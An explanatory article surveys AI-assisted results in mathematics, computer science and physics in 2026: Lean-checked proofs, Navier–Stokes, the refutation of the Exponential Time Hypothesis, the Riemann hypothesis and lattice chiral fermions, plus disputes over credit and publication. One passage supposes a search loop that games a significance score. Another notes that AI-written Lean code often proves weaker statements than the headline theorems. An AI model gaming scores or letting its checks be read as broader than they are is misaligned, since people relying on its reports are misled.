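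More kinds of results can become easy to check, though. The best programs for quantum computers, for example, are nearly impossible to test, because ordinary computers can't simulate the large ones and today's quantum computers are too small to run them. So DeepMind's researchers built a library in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and required the agents to prove both that each program was correct and how much computing it would need. These proofs show that a program works without anyone having to run it. On 6 November 2026 the researchers reported that a program for one common arithmetic operation had become 290 times more efficient.

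A good verifier also lets a system safely try ideas that may be wrong. Automatic tools for improving quantum programs usually make only small rewrites that are certain to preserve the program's meaning, so their results stay close to the original design. In October, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, let models propose designs without that restriction and checked the results with a separate evaluator. They improved on the best known designs in seven of eight tasks and found a new kind of design in the eighth.

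### What a formal proof guarantees

Lean, which dates from 2013, is the closest thing mathematics has to the perfect verifier in the table. It addresses the problem that no mathematician can personally check every result their work relies on, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". To formalise a proof, someone rewrites it as Lean code, in which every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems. A small core program, the kernel, then checks each step.

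Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, describe this as a "small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it comes from a famous professor or from a model that has been wrong 499 times. The kernel has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through, and it could have others. But Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it with separate software. A false theorem would then have to get past more than one program.

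Formalising a proof used to be so laborious that few mathematicians bothered, but AI has quickly changed this. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can follow to verify their own papers. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, wrote in his introduction to the post that he probably wouldn't have believed it in 2024. Exact checking has become easy in much of mathematics, which may be one reason results there came so much sooner than forecasters expected.

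Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the author meant. For example, 3 minus 5 equals 0 in Lean's standard whole-number arithmetic, because that number system has no negative numbers. Someone who forgets this can write a theorem that looks familiar but means something else. Worse, if a definition accidentally describes an object that can't exist, one can prove anything about it, and Lean will correctly accept the proof.

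OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, says that readers should run certain tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for this release. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, the post adds that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper.

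OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It said only that the code went with the papers. Those 38 theorems may all be true, and the code proves what it states. The risk is that a reader sees "checked in Lean" and assumes that it applies to the headline. To avoid this, someone has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which is much less work than reading a long proof. Three of the papers have since been withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Three papers are too few to prove anything, but a proof checker does catch sign errors.

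A careless formalisation can also cause trouble for later work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accept that AI has become remarkably good at formal proof and favour a large, coordinated effort to use it. But they warn that a rushed attempt would probably do lasting damage. Mathematicians build on one another's definitions, so a poor one can be hard to replace once many theorems depend on it.

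Lean also doesn't test whether a theorem is interesting. It will accept a proof that 1,387 plus 2,456 equals 3,843, and a machine could produce an unlimited number of new theorems like that.

### What the loop leaves to people

Novikov and colleagues wrote that with AlphaEvolve, the human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?". Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, supplied most of the open problems on which it made progress and advised on how to pose them. Eighteen months later the agents were far more capable, but the division of labour in DeepMind's quantum work was similar. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), people chose the research direction, wrote the specifications and supervised the agents.

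So-called AI scientists automate more than this. They can come up with ideas, run computer experiments and write the paper. In August 2026, *Position* (2026) reviewed many of these systems and found that in every case people still started the process and judged the final output. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a newer system in which a director agent tests one hypothesis at a time with the help of other agents, while scientists decide which hypotheses to pursue. In its autonomous mode, the system chooses the hypotheses itself. Letting a machine choose therefore poses little technical difficulty, but it is much harder to know whether it has chosen well.

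Building the verifier can take a lot of human work. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores led to valid solutions. Both findings may be right if a first version of the verifier takes hours to write but its flaws take months to find.

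Small choices in the scoring can matter a lot. In one problem, Georgiev and his co-authors tried to arrange cylinders so that every one touched every other. Counting the cylinders that touched would have given no credit for a near miss. Scoring by the distances between cylinders worked better and faster, because the score improved as the cylinders got closer to touching. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. Even for the commercial version, Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* doesn't include the evaluator among the three main components, which it lists as the models, the program database and the software that writes prompts.

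Nobody has a good automatic score for significance, and Lean can't check it. When AlphaEvolve found an unusual construction for a problem in geometry, Tao saw something in it worth pursuing and wrote a new paper. A company could train a model to predict which results experts will value, and this might well help sort through hundreds of manuscripts. But the model would learn from results that experts already appreciate, and a search loop would soon find results that score well without being significant.

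## What has AI discovered in mathematics and computer science?

When Altman spoke in November 2026, AI had already settled a Millennium Prize problem and overturned a basic assumption of computer science, and both results were public. The most famous result of the autumn, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, appeared on 20 November. Altman's remark has no exact date, so the proof may have come before or after it. The proof came from an Anthropic employee, so Altman had no obvious way to know about it early.

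| Date in 2026 | Result | Source | Public when Altman spoke? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Smooth fluid motion can break down (Navier–Stokes) | OpenAI | Yes |
| 6 October | Results on 372 problems | OpenAI | Yes |
| 26–27 October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Yes |
| 26 October | A conjecture about waves is true | OpenAI | Yes |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | An Anthropic employee with Claude | Depends on the day |
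| 2 December | The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no | Anthropic | No |
| 2 December | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is true | Google DeepMind | No |

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to fluids such as air and water. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance and ignore its molecules. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to speed up without limit at some point within a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or a blowup. Viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly, works against blowup.

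OpenAI's system proved that a fluid can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite. In the company's paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin, spinning ever faster as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. The hard part was keeping the force smooth, because an infinite force could easily produce infinite speed. The fluid's own motion had to produce the blowup, which required huge terms in the equations to cancel almost perfectly.

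The official wording of the prize problem lets the solver choose the force, so the proof answers the question as the Clay Institute posed it. The proof doesn't show that a fluid can blow up when no force acts on it. It also has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast.

OpenAI's staff steered this work a good deal. On 1 September they heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. They asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, and they added some easier problems. About 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in around 50 hours by finding a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it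 from the other problems. They gave these agents the Euler result and switched to a further trained version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex to pass the best ideas from each group to the others, including the group that found the proof.

So the agents found the proof, but people kept deciding where the effort should go, much as a research director would. The proof took 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), or about 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

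The proof also relied heavily on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had found a way to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a force too rough to satisfy the prize rules. The remaining step was to get a blowup with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

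GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, turned the proof into Lean code in another 17 hours, and the code passed the checker. Pearl reported that some readers later worried that the code proved a weaker statement than the paper did. Experts can settle this by reading the formal statement.

### The release of 6 October

Four weeks later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same internal model, with results on 372 problems. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. People therefore steered the model far less than they had on Navier–Stokes.

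The success rate was about 9% (372 of 4,000 problems), which is impressive for problems that were still open. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT's Pro mode. If the failures took as much, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per success. A mathematician who got publishable results on open problems at that rate would be extraordinarily productive.

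But the rate doesn't measure how much of mathematics AI can do, because the 4,000 weren't a random sample of open problems. Some problems stay open because they are very hard, and others because nobody has spent much time on them. The 372 also include problems on which the model made only partial progress, so the share it fully solved is lower.

We can't predict from the rate what would happen with more computing power, either. If every problem had the same 9.3% chance of being solved on each run, ten independent runs would solve about 62% of them. If the model could solve those 372 and none of the rest, ten runs would still solve 9.3%. The true figure is presumably in between, and OpenAI would have to repeat the runs to find it. Navier–Stokes is some evidence that a much larger effort can solve problems that one short run can't.

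It is also unclear how many of the papers are right. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 (0.4%) the next day, but a day isn't long to look for mistakes in that many papers. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction in it. Roughly 400 of the papers had no Lean code. OpenAI warned that some of these results could have problems and promised to fix them quickly.

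The most important result in the release was about prime numbers. Mathematicians have a formula for estimating how many primes are below a given number. Below a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is wrong by only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the estimate always stays about this accurate, with an error for numbers up to $x$ that grows only slightly faster than $x^{1/2}$, the square root of $x$.

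OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in which the power can be larger than a half but is still a fixed number below 1. Before this, nobody could rule out errors that grew faster than any such power. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

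Number theorists studied this proof closely. They had expected any proof to need new concepts, but this one combined well-known ideas in a surprising way, including techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology had pioneered. This makes it a good test of whether AI only finishes off what people had neglected, which was roughly Georgiev and colleagues' verdict on AlphaEvolve. Very good mathematicians badly wanted this result but hadn't seen how to combine the ideas. A person had edited the write-up to make it easier to read.

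### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about how long it takes to solve a kind of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose you are drawing up a guest list under many rules, each with three parts, such as "Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays at home". A list satisfies a rule if at least one of the three parts is true. The puzzle is to find out whether any list satisfies every rule. With $n$ possible guests there are $2^n$ lists, so 30 guests give about a billion, and each extra guest doubles the number. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the general problem, in which the guests are variables that can be true or false. Many practical problems, such as timetabling and computer chip design, can be translated into this form.

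Computer scientists had found much better methods than trying every list. The best needed roughly $1.31^n$ steps on the hardest puzzles, which is still exponential growth, since each extra variable multiplies the work by about 1.31. Around 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized that there is some fixed number $c$ greater than 1 such that every method needs at least about $c^n$ steps on the hardest puzzles. If they were right, researchers might get from 1.31 down to 1.2, or even 1.01, but they could not get below $c$.

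The AI systems found methods that have no such limit. Their running time is $2^{o(n)}$, where $o(n)$ is a quantity whose ratio to $n$ approaches zero as $n$ grows. The square root of $n$, for example, is 10% of $n$ when $n$ is 100, and 0.1% when $n$ is a million. For any $c$ above 1, a method of this kind needs fewer than $c^n$ steps once $n$ is large enough.

The table shows how many times the work doubles with each method. An entry of 39 means about $2^{39}$ steps. The last column shows an example of $2^{o(n)}$ growth, not the running time of the new algorithms.

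| Variables | Trying everything | Best earlier methods | A method that takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | about 39 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | about 3,900 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 390,000 | 1,000 |

Even the method in the last column would not be efficient by the usual standard. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps is at most a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$, and $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ eventually exceeds every such power. Whether 3-SAT has an efficient method is the P versus NP problem, another Millennium problem, which is still open. Popular AI (2026) makes this point in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* and adds that the result does not offer a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

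OpenAI's algorithm offers no practical shortcut for any 3-SAT puzzle that a real computer could hold. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm does anything beyond trying every possibility. The better of its two versions needs about $2^{131071}$ variables or clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

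The refutation matters because much other work depended on the hypothesis. Proving that a problem has no fast solution is very hard, so for 25 years researchers often proved the weaker result that a fast solution to their problem would also give a surprisingly fast solution to 3-SAT. If the hypothesis was true, their problem had to be hard. These conditional proofs are still valid, but the hypothesis they assume is false, so they no longer show that any problem is hard.

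The supposed lower limit is wrong for some problems, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, or finding the largest set of points with no links between them. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane had shown that a $2^{o(n)}$ method for 3-SAT or any such problem gives a $2^{o(n)}$ method for the others. Researchers had cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis as the reason not to expect such a method.

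Other problems may still be hard, but the evidence for this is gone. For many of them, that evidence relied on a stronger assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which covers puzzles with longer rules. It held that as the permitted length of the rules grows, the running time of the best possible method approaches that of trying every possible solution. OpenAI's algorithm also works for longer rules, so the stronger hypothesis is false too.

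One example is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another. Biologists use similar measures to compare DNA. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for two texts of $n$ letters. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that any substantially faster exact method would refute the strong hypothesis, which many people took as a good reason to stop looking for one. The hypothesis's refutation removes that reason, but it hasn't given anyone a faster method. The problem may well be as hard as everyone thought, and the refutation may not affect related arguments that rely on weaker assumptions.

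Results that don't rely on either hypothesis are unaffected. For example, 3-SAT is still among the hardest problems in the class NP and has no known efficient algorithm. The weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December are a separate matter.

The evidence for the refutation is very strong because two companies reached it separately. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic (2026) published its own algorithm in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which can also count a puzzle's solutions. Anthropic says an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both refutations have Lean versions. Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though its speed-up is weaker than the paper's but still enough to refute the hypothesis.

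The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that people had posted simpler proofs of the result within days. This suggests that a short proof had been available for years and that experts had missed it, quite possibly because most of them believed the hypothesis and had little reason to look for one. An AI system can be told to try both sides of a question, as OpenAI's agents were with Navier–Stokes, without risking anyone's career.

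### Waves and needles

On the same day, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is about how waves concentrate and how that concentration changes over time (Parolari, 2026, *OpenAI asegura que su inteligencia artificial logró resolver tres problemas científicos*). A wave can pile up sharply at one place for a moment, but the conjecture is, roughly, that it can't do so for much of the time, so averaging over time gives a smoother picture than any single moment.

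The proof works in every dimension, and it also settles the Kakeya conjecture. A shape can have room for a needle of fixed length pointing in every possible direction and still have zero volume. The Kakeya conjecture is that such a shape must have the full dimension of the space around it, so in three dimensions it can't be as thin as an ordinary surface. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had announced a proof for three dimensions in 2025, but the higher dimensions were still open. The conjecture is linked to waves because a wave can travel in narrow beams, which overlap much as the needles do. OpenAI published a Lean version of this proof too. The third result announced that day was in physics.

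### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, six weeks after the weaker version, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. That day Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, warned that experts still had to check that the theorem in the Lean code really was the Riemann hypothesis. They had done so by the next day, when the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean both endorsed the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge's code also proves a more general version for a family of related functions.

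The proof is about 17 million lines long, and nobody can usefully read it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called that version an "unreadable travesty of slop". The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so people could check the statement in a day and leave the computer to check the proof.

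Alpöge played a large part in the most famous result of the autumn, although the headline of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits only AI. He had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. By his own account, reported by MoveTheNeedle.news, he began with an easier setting and then steered the search towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the October release that a machine can work with little human direction, since most of the papers in that release needed only a prompt.

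Mathematicians are now trying to find out why the proof works. On 1 December, hundreds of them attended a talk on it by the number theorist Jack Thorne at Cambridge's mathematics department, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Two results from December

The December results can't have influenced what Altman said in November, but they are evidence of whether he was right. On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. When you spin a globe, every point moves except those on its axis, so the rotation maps the axis to itself. The problem was whether something similar always happens in a certain kind of space with infinitely many dimensions. More precisely, it was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the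 whole space and the subspace containing only zero.

An internal Anthropic model resolved the invariant subspace problem in the negative by finding an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The paper containing the proof is only five pages long, so AI proofs of famous problems can be readable.

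On the same day, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, but some larger number systems don't have this property. If you allow the square root of −5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. A number system's class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails there. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each class group occurs.

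A team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Computers checked the main theorems, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). The result is partial and an expert was in charge, so it is less striking than the others. But it means that three competing companies' AI systems produced serious new mathematics within three months, so OpenAI's success in September can't have been a fluke or depended on a secret only OpenAI had.

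### Is solving the problem the point?

Many mathematicians think the companies are pursuing the wrong goal. On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Terence Tao was among them. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that racing to solve famous ones as benchmarks harms mathematics. They see solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

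The proxy used to work well because people had to understand a problem deeply to solve it, and their failed attempts often produced useful theories. An AI system can solve a problem without anyone understanding it. The clearest example is the Riemann proof, which came ten weeks after the declaration. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why.

Still, an unexplained answer can be very useful. Mathematicians had proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and all of those results are now known to be true. Researchers can use the answer on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to identify which of their lower limits they can no longer rely on. Understanding can also come after the solution, as it did within two weeks for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The medallists are right that a solved problem is no longer good evidence of understanding, but it doesn't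 follow that AI proofs make understanding harder to reach. That will depend on whether enough people still want to spend years explaining results that a machine has already found.

Jake Boggan, a graph theory enthusiast, had spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, which says that you can always follow the edges of certain solid shapes to visit every corner exactly once and return to the start. The October release included a proof of the conjecture. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, Boggan compared the news to hearing that an ex-girlfriend had died suddenly.

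Others object to the speed and volume. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* reports that academics have called OpenAI's mass of papers a "giant bomb". Some of the researchers it quotes called the breakthroughs fantastic, while others found the pace "psychologically taxing". A week before the October release, a group of mathematicians that advises AI companies had asked them to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Constantin reports that the group, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, feared "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

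Altman refuses to slow down, and said on the Cheeky Pint podcast in October that "humanity deserves fundamental knowledge" and that OpenAI shouldn't be "sitting on a major fundamental science discovery". This is a good argument against hiding a finished proof, but a much weaker answer to the advisory group, which wanted OpenAI either to give outsiders the same tools or to wait to work on the problems until it could. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly.

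However, OpenAI has changed how it publishes. For the three results of 26 October, it appointed outside experts, whom it calls shepherds, to advise on how to release each one. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents this as an experiment in response to feedback from academics. The shepherds for the Exponential Time Hypothesis are Ryan Williams of MIT and Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. The physics group, under the Nobel laureate David Gross, decided to hold back the AI-written material and write up the result itself. OpenAI had already announced that the result existed, but it was willing to wait when the experts asked it to.

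Shepherds may be the best available way to get a result understood quickly, because they know the field and can recruit others who do. But OpenAI admits that its choice of shepherds affects who gets involved first and gives some people information that others lack. Pearl compares the scheme to the warlord in the film *Mad Max: Fury Road* who doles out water to his thirsty subjects. The comparison is unkind, but a young mathematician outside the chosen group might find it fair. Publishing everything for everyone at once would avoid this problem but bring back the flood of results.

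### Who gets the credit?

The arguments over credit began with Navier–Stokes. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Alpöge had solved several closely related problems with the help of various AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of a blowup in the Euler equations. They planned to write it up properly, but felt they had to publish early after OpenAI heard about their progress. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop".

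Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work that he and Alpöge had done using OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, and that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It acknowledged that the pair's result on the Euler equations with a force came first, and pointed out that its own Euler result was for a fluid without one. OpenAI said it was unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out.

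Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) focuses on whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, a rumour of a rival's success was enough for it to start its own attempt, and it had 10,000 agents to put on the problem. Mathematicians with a promising idea now have good reason not to share it with a company that could finish the work in four days.

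There is also no agreement on who should be listed as a paper's author. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), in Quanta Magazine, reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company and says it doesn't seek academic credit for its internal models' discoveries. Anthropic lists Claude as the author of some papers, including the one on invariant subspaces.

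Authorship traditionally combines credit for the idea with responsibility for mistakes, and AI has separated the two. If a model found the whole argument, it is misleading to present a person as the discoverer, but a model can't answer for an error five years later. An August paper about Riemann's zeta function, with Claude as its author, lists the roles separately. It attributes the argument and its verification to Claude, and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Ralph Furman and Alpöge "take responsibility for its communication". This seems sensible, because readers learn where the proof came from and whom to write to if they find a mistake.

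## What has AI discovered in physics, biology and medicine?

Claims in physics, biology and medicine usually need to be tested by experiment, unlike mathematical proofs. By the autumn of 2026, AI had contributed to several striking results in these fields, but experiments had confirmed less than the headlines implied.

In the table, a proposal is a theoretical construction that makes no new testable prediction. A hypothesis is a claim about nature that an experiment could prove wrong, and a confirmed finding is a hypothesis that has passed such an experiment.

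| Case | Public by | Who chose the question | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins that stick to a chosen target | August 2026 | Anthropic's researchers | Confirmed finding |
| Candidate antibiotics | September 2026 | A university laboratory | Each is a hypothesis until the laboratory tests it |
| An enzyme system in viruses | 23 September 2026 | Anthropic's researchers, in broad terms | Partly confirmed, function unknown |
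| The Standard Model on a lattice | October 2026 | A physicist | Proposal |
| Explanations of mouse brain data | 15 November 2026 | The scientists who collected the data | Hypotheses awaiting a test |

### Defining the Standard Model

The physics result that OpenAI announced on 26 October concerns the mathematical foundations of quantum field theory, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). The people who guided the work chose to write it up themselves, but another physics result from the same month already has a detailed public paper, which better shows what AI can do in theoretical physics.

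The paper is about the Standard Model, the theory of the known fundamental particles and every force between them except gravity. Experiments agree with it extremely well, but physicists have never had a complete definition of it. They mostly calculate by starting with particles that don't interact and adding a series of corrections. This is very accurate when the forces are weak, but it doesn't specify exactly what the series approximates.

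One way to define such a theory completely is to replace continuous space and time with a lattice, a four-dimensional grid of points. Matter particles sit on the points, and forces on the links between neighbouring points. Physicists can then compute every quantity with a finite, though enormous, calculation and study what happens as the spacing shrinks. This method works very well for the strong force, which holds quarks together inside protons.

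It has not worked for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. A spinning particle is left-handed or right-handed depending on which way it spins relative to its direction of travel, and the weak force treats the two differently. A lattice version of the Standard Model must therefore keep left-handed and right-handed particles separate, which is very hard.

Suppose the points are a distance $a$ apart. In the simplest lattice equation for a particle with momentum $p$, the momentum appears as $\sin(ap)/a$. For small $p$ this is nearly $p$, as it should be. But the sine is also zero when $p = \pi/a$, so the equation describes a second particle that behaves just like the first. This happens in each of the four directions, which gives $2^4 = 16$ particles instead of one. Half of the 16 have the wrong handedness. Kenneth Wilson found a term that makes the 15 extra particles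 too heavy to matter, but it mixes left-handed and right-handed particles. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya then proved that no lattice equation meeting a few reasonable conditions can avoid both problems.

Physicists eventually got around the theorem by slightly relaxing one of its conditions. In their version, called overlap fermions, the lattice has an exact form of handedness, but which particles count as left-handed depends on the surrounding force field. This dependence leaves part of the calculation undefined. Any calculation adds up contributions from all possible force fields, and each contribution has a size and a phase, which is an angle. Overlap fermions determine the size but not the phase. Physicists must choose a phase for every field so that it varies smoothly with the field, depends almost entirely on nearby links and respects gauge invariance, the rule that predictions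 can't depend on arbitrary choices of labelling.

Martin Lüscher found such a choice for forces like electromagnetism. He gradually shrank the potential, from which physicists calculate a field's strength, to zero and tracked the phase along the way. This method fails for the weak and strong forces because one part of the field strength shrinks in proportion to the potential and another shrinks with its square. Shrinking the potential can therefore make a field too strong for the method, even if it was weak enough at the start. For example, if the two parts are 8 and −8, they cancel, but halving the potential makes them 4 and −2, which leaves a strength of 2.

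Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who also works at OpenAI, found another method in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026). He compares the lattice with finer and finer ones instead of shrinking the potential. Their spacings are a third, a ninth and so on of the original. He reconstructs a smooth field from the original links, then reads it off on each finer lattice.

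What he needs is the phase that builds up when the field changes and then returns to where it began. Each comparison gives this phase on a coarser lattice divided by the phase on the next finer one. If the phases are $p_0, p_1, p_2$ and so on, multiplying the comparisons together cancels everything in between:

$$\frac{p_0}{p_1} \times \frac{p_1}{p_2} \times \frac{p_2}{p_3} = \frac{p_0}{p_3}$$

As the lattice gets finer, the last phase tends to 1, leaving only $p_0$. Proving this was the hard part, because a finer lattice has more points and each one contributes a small error. The total error stays small because the charges of the particles in the Standard Model balance, which also makes the theory consistent.

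The construction requires that the charges balance and that the lattice be a finite box whose opposite sides join up. The force field must also be "admissible", which means that carrying a particle around any small square of links changes its internal state only slightly. The limit on this change doesn't depend on the size of the lattice. For theories other than the Standard Model, Craig also uses a condition on how the particles pair up, which he thinks may be a limitation of his method.

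### What GPT-6 Astra contributed

Craig chose the problem and proposed extending Lüscher's result by refining the lattice. He then went through several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts before reaching what he calls an "Astra-led proof". The paper combines sections he wrote with his extensive rewrites of the model's proof. He credits the specialists Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir with asking probing questions throughout the project, and describes both the model and the human experts as essential.

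A person had the idea, and the model turned it into a proof of well over a hundred pages. The work involved much more human direction than most of OpenAI's October mathematics papers, and was closer to how Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis.

Astra also carried out the checks that Craig and his colleagues proposed. The Lean version compiled without errors and has no unproved gaps, but it was AI agents that checked whether its statements matched the mathematics in the paper. Craig points out that a physics paper can go wrong in ways Lean can't catch, so he also worked through a simpler two-dimensional version and a second derivation. The second derivation does the steps in roughly the opposite order and agrees with the first to the degree physicists would expect.

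Better evidence came from outside OpenAI in November. Edward Witten, one of the most respected theoretical physicists alive, wrote in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026) that Craig had "finally constructed" a lattice version general enough to include the Standard Model. Witten reached the same goal by filling in the force field between the lattice points and letting the matter particles move through continuous space, so the 15 extra particles never appear. Another physicist, Hsu, independently proposed the same variant.

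Witten's version covers any set of particles whose charges balance, without Craig's extra pairing condition. He also notes that several people had made roughly similar proposals before. As with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an AI-assisted proof came first and a more general or simpler argument followed within weeks.

### What remains unproved in physics

Craig accurately calls his result a "candidate" definition. Nobody has proved that the lattice theory approaches a sensible theory of interacting particles as the spacing goes to zero, or that it satisfies reflection positivity, a property physicists use to ensure that a lattice theory corresponds to a proper quantum theory. The admissible fields also fall into separate groups, and one overall phase for each group is still undetermined, though physical requirements may fix these phases.

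The admissibility condition is probably harmless. Witten explains that for forces that weaken at short distances, the fields on a fine enough lattice are expected to meet it anyway.

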